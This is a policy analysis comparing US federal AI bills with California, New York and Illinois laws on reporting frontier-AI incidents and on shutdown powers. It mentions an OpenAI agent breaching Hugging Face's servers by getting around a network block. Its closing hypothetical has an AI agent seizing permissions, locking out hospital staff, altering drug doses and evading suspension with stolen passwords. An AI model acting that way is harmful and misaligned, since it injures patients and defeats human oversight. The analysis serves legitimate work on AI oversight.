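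The three AI bills would be more useful in combination. Moran's bill has the best list of warning signs and the strongest protection for candid reports. The FRONTIER Act has the shortest deadline, a required response plan and the most careful procedure for emergency orders. However, companies should be able to challenge a provisional order in court. Only the Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to obey an order. Without that requirement, Commerce could order a developer to restrict one dangerous capability and find that the developer could only turn off the whole model.

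Combining these proposals would require deciding which department is in charge. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act are both before the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and both rely on the Commerce Department, which already has a center that tests advanced models. The Kill Switch Act is before the Committee on Homeland Security and relies on CISA, which has more experience with intrusions and infrastructure. A workable arrangement would have Commerce receive reports and judge how dangerous a model is, but require it to pass urgent reports to CISA immediately so that CISA can warn and help the operators at risk. The broader AI bill that Lieu has promised by the end of December would be an obvious place to propose this.

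## State reporting laws and how they would overlap with federal rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws mostly set shorter deadlines than the AI Kill Switch Act but cover far fewer incidents. The federal bills are still before Congress. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor.

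### The three laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date because New York rewrote it after passing it. The first version, summarized by Willkie (2025), barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The current text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, completely replaces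 the original. It drops the ban on release and requires developers to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Hochul wanted to adopt California's 15-day deadline and require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders held out for a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred.

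Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 29 May 2026, and its governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Illinois laws passed before June take effect by default on the following 1 January. Legislators modelled the law on California's and New York's, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), but added a yearly audit by an independent third party.

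| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 by default |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
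| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

New York's choice of a financial regulator has some logic, because banks and insurers already report cyberattacks to the department within 72 hours. The department will also charge large AI developers for the cost of running the new office. The Kill Switch Act gives CISA a similar job but provides no funding for it.

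### Who must report, and what happens if they don't

In California and New York, the reporting duty binds any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. New York's text counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The developer does not need to earn anything from the model or offer it to anyone, so both laws cover developers that keep their models internal or only publish weights. The Kill Switch Act mostly leaves out both groups. The state laws don't cover a company that only hosts or resells someone else's model, but the Kill Switch Act might.

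A company counts as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Unlike the Kill Switch Act's test, this one counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In New York, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

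Under the California and New York laws, only large developers face fines. A start-up that trained a very powerful model but had little revenue would have to report an incident, but neither law sets a penalty for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state attorney general has to sue to collect a fine. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

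These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with $25 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 21 minutes. The Kill Switch Act's daily fines could quickly exceed $1 million. The state laws probably rely more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than on the fine.

### What the states receive and publish

A report in California or New York can be very short. Each state's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel.

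California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's designated office can send them to any other government body. Both exemptions cover only reports filed with the designated office, so a 24-hour alert to the police would be exempt from disclosure only if the ordinary exemptions for police records covered it.

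California has not yet produced official figures on these incidents. The reporting section of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a yearly report of anonymized, combined information from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. California may well report very few incidents, for a reason largely unrelated to how safely models behave.

### The injury condition

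California and New York list the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the FRONTIER Act: weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control and dangerous deception. But in both states, weight theft and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same condition for weight theft.

The injury condition greatly narrows what developers must report under SB 53. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 hurt nobody, and the theft of a model's weights normally hurts nobody for some time. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could have no incident to report under the law.

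OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it could be reportable in California only as deception. The exclusion for testing probably would not have applied, because ExploitGym was not designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI could have argued that getting around a network block is not deception, or that the breach did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A company's duty to report should not depend on such arguments when its agents have broken into someone else's servers.

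The injury condition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which requires a developer to alert an authority when a "critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has caused an injury. Read literally, the law therefore doesn't require an urgent warning that an out-of-control model is about to injure someone for the first time, unless the incident also fits another category. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and could fix it by deleting a few words from the definition.

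### SB 1047 and the missing shutdown power

California nearly required a kill switch two years before Lieu and Moran proposed one. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down fully before they started training it. They would also have had to write down the conditions for using it and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident that injured no one could still have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

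The bill applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, based on average cloud prices when training began. The Kill Switch Act does not specify which date's prices to use.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the Kill Switch Act's cost threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which kept the incident reports but dropped the shutdown requirement.

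Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or gives the state power to order a shutdown. For Illinois, the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds incident reports and whistleblower protection. Neither source mentions a shutdown mechanism or a power to order a shutdown.

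The closest thing to a stop power is a filing rule in New York. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This is closer to company registration than to a safety control, since a developer with a current statement would comply even if its model were dangerous. In an emergency, a state would have to persuade the company to act or get a court to issue an injunction under another law.

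### Reporting to DHS and the states

Federal law can displace state law through preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find a state law preempted because it makes the federal law impossible to obey or obstructs the federal law's purpose.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause, and a company can easily send one report to DHS and another to California. State reporting laws would therefore almost certainly remain in force, and companies would have to comply with both the state and federal rules. The Act's shutdown duty would almost certainly not displace state laws either, because none of them forbids a company to build a shutdown mechanism.

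The bill overrides state public records laws, so DHS could share a company's report with New York without exposing it to a records request there.

The bill's shield against disclosure is weaker for reports that states send to DHS. It covers information that "a covered entity" submits to the Secretary under the bill. If California's emergency office forwarded a report to DHS, the company would not have submitted that copy, and California's records exemption does not bind a federal agency. Someone could request the copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and DHS would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, which would probably protect most of the report. Still, a state official who has to consider trade secrets before sharing might hesitate. Congress could solve the problem by extending the shield to reports received from states.

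### Whether California would accept a federal report

SB 53 lets companies avoid reporting twice. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, if the law is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Breaking the federal rule would then count as breaking California's. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

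The Kill Switch Act's normal deadline would pass this test because both laws allow 15 days. The two starting points, "discovering" an incident and becoming "aware" of one, mean much the same thing.

Most of the bill's triggers are broader than California's. Concealment counts without any increase in catastrophic risk, and loss of control counts without an injury. But the bill would miss some incidents that California covers:

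- **Theft of weights by a person.** If a thief used a stolen model to injure someone, California would require a report. The Kill Switch Act would not, unless the harm reached 10 deaths or $100 million or another category applied.
- **Mass injury with few deaths.** A model might help someone make a chemical weapon that seriously injured 60 people and killed none. California would count this because more than 50 people were seriously injured, but the Kill Switch Act's harm category counts only deaths and economic damage.
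- **Accidents during testing.** California excludes only deception in a test designed to elicit it. If a model escaped during a hacking test and its actions injured someone, California would want a report, while the federal exclusion for "structured testing" might excuse the company.

The bill also has no 24-hour rule for danger to life. This is probably the biggest obstacle, because the federal standard must be "substantially equivalent" to all the reporting required by that section of SB 53, including the urgent alert. That wording allows small differences, but a 15-day wait while people are in danger goes beyond that.

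The bill as drafted probably should not qualify. It could come much closer to qualifying if DHS added a 24-hour alert to its rules. However, DHS might lack the authority to shorten the deadline, and the bill does not direct DHS to revise the definition of an incident. California would also have to issue a regulation before any company could switch, and it could choose not to.

California also has reason to be careful because a developer that switched to the federal rule would no longer have to report to the state, and DHS would have no duty to pass anything on. The state's emergency office might then learn about an incident in Los Angeles from the news. It could reasonably ask DHS for an information-sharing agreement before designating the federal rule.

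New York has the same kind of clause with a better safeguard, which requires a developer that follows a federal rule to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. The Kill Switch Act would not meet New York's test because its 15-day deadline is five times as long as the state's 72 hours. The seven-day deadline in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also be too long. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule should meet both states' tests, because it uses nearly the same wording as New York's rule and covers more incidents.

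### Preemption in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make these equivalence clauses mostly irrelevant. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws such as those on fraud or negligence, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

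The word "new" is ambiguous. On a natural reading, the clause spares duties that already exist when the Act passes, which by 2027 would include those in all three state laws. But the summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would start with the text and might give a sponsor's summary little weight. If the sponsors want to replace those laws, the bill should name them.

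The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days after enactment to open its channel for incident reports. If the bar on state duties took effect immediately, developers might have nowhere to file a report until the channel opened. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal channel was working.

The clause is narrower than the three-year bar in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI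 safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised approach that would keep state laws more protective than the federal law and displace weaker ones. Trahan calls this a federal floor, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no bill text had followed.

A federal floor could still remove much of the existing state law. The FRONTIER Act has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and doesn't require an injury, so California's reporting duty looks weaker and might disappear. New York's has the same deadline as the FRONTIER Act but a narrower list of incidents. States would remain free to write stricter rules, such as a 24-hour deadline for every loss of control.

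Much of the overlap would depend on how the final text compared state and federal rules. A state rule might be stricter about deadlines but looser about which incidents count, so someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. States would also need continued access to the reports. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them, but California's reports currently go to an emergency office and New York's to a financial regulator. It would be simple to let each state choose which office receives its copy.

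### Lieu's position and the case for one national rule

Lieu does not oppose preemption as such. Broadband Breakfast reports that in December 2025 he accepted that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". When President Trump issued an executive order that month to restrict state regulation of AI, Lieu's office responded that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state law. On 9 November, Lieu again asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from the federal government or from 50 states. But he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard. His position is much closer to Trahan's revised approach than to the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

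AI companies have generally asked for one national rule. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53's equivalence clause partly does this. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September but said it would prefer a federal standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, also argues for a national rule, promising developers clear rules and an end to the "patchwork" of state regulation.

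Differences between state laws have not made incident reporting very burdensome so far. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks. A developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states. The extra cost would be trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

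The industry's argument about the future is stronger. If 20 more states passed laws with different definitions, staff could spend the first day of an emergency deciding which forms to fill in instead of containing the model. A model sold in New York is also sold everywhere else, and federal agencies have classified intelligence and specialist testers that a state emergency office lacks.

The best argument against a single federal rule is that Congress has not passed one. California could require reports in 2026 because it did not wait for Congress. State enforcement also provides a backup if a federal department ignores a report or is lenient with a favoured company. A federal floor would preserve the states' role, and a common form would limit the paperwork.

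The case for one national rule is much stronger for shutdown orders than for incident reports. Several governments can read the same report without conflict. But if California told a company to stop a model and DHS told it to keep the model running for hospitals, the company could not obey both. No state claims the power to order a shutdown today, so Congress could reserve it to the federal government without taking anything from the states.

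### One incident from hour 0 to day 15

Suppose a company sells an AI agent built on its own frontier model, which meets the thresholds of every law and bill. A hospital group in California uses the agent to manage drug pumps, and customers in New York and Illinois use the same model. Suppose also that the three AI bills have passed unchanged and that their rules are in force, as is CISA's rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber reporting law. The FRONTIER Act might displace the state laws, but in this example each law applies separately.

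At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the company learns that the agent has changed its own permissions, locked out the hospital's staff and continued to alter patients' doses. The company suspends the agent's account, but the agent has already used stolen passwords to start sessions under other accounts. Other hospitals depend on the model, so the company searches for the sessions one by one instead of stopping the whole model. At 15:00 an overdose injures a patient, and the company is told immediately. The company closes the last session at 15:00 on Tuesday, 30 hours after the first warning.

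| Law or bill | By 24 hours | By 72 hours | By day 7 | By day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Suitable authority, by 15:00 Tuesday | – | – | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March |
| New York RAISE Act | Suitable authority, by 15:00 Tuesday | Department of Financial Services, by 15:00 Thursday | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Urgent report, by 15:00 Tuesday | Emergency agency and attorney general, by 15:00 Thursday | – | – |
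| FRONTIER Act | Law enforcement, by 9:00 Tuesday | Commerce, by 9:00 Thursday | – | – |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Possibly, under Commerce's rule for imminent harm | Possibly, under the same rule | Commerce, by 9:00 on 8 March at the latest | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | – | – | – | DHS, by 16 March |
| CIRCIA | – | Hospital group to CISA, by 9:00 Thursday | – | – |

**Hour 0.** The agent is defying instructions in a high-stakes setting, which already counts as a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act. DHS could order the company to stop the model immediately, but the company doesn't have to tell DHS anything yet. The deadlines in the other two federal AI bills have also started. The state deadlines probably haven't, because nobody is hurt yet. They start at 15:00, when the overdose turns the loss of control into a critical safety incident. New York's law applies even though the patient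 is in California, because it covers any frontier model operating at least partly in New York.

The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline for alerting law enforcement falls at 9:00 on Tuesday, six hours before the danger ends. The police could warn the hospital or press the company to stop the model, but only Commerce could issue an order under that Act, and the police have no duty to call Commerce. The state alerts are not due until 15:00, when the company closes the last session.

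By Thursday, 72 hours in, Commerce, New York and Illinois have received written reports from the company. CISA also has one from the hospital group, assuming the group recognized a substantial cyber incident on Monday morning. The agency that would run the Kill Switch Act could therefore hear about the incident from the victim 12 days before the AI company had to report it to the agency. New York could also forward its report to DHS. An order could still be useful at this stage if the same fault might affect other hospitals.

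Moran's bill requires a report to Commerce by the following Monday, day 7. Commerce must set a shorter deadline for imminent harm, so the company would probably have had to report earlier in this case. The report must also describe what the company is doing to reduce the risk, which the state forms do not require.

**On day 15**, Tuesday 16 March, the Kill Switch Act and SB 53 reports are both due. By then the company should have a decent idea of what went wrong, but the danger will have been over for two weeks. Without the FRONTIER Act, the company would owe six written reports about the same event: one each to DHS, Commerce, California and New York, and two to Illinois.

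Under the laws states have passed, whether a company must report an incident also depends heavily on luck. If a nurse had disconnected the pump before the overdose, the company probably would not have had to report anything to California or New York, unless the agent's behavior also counted as deceiving its developer. The three federal AI bills would still have required a report, because the agent would have been just as far out of control.
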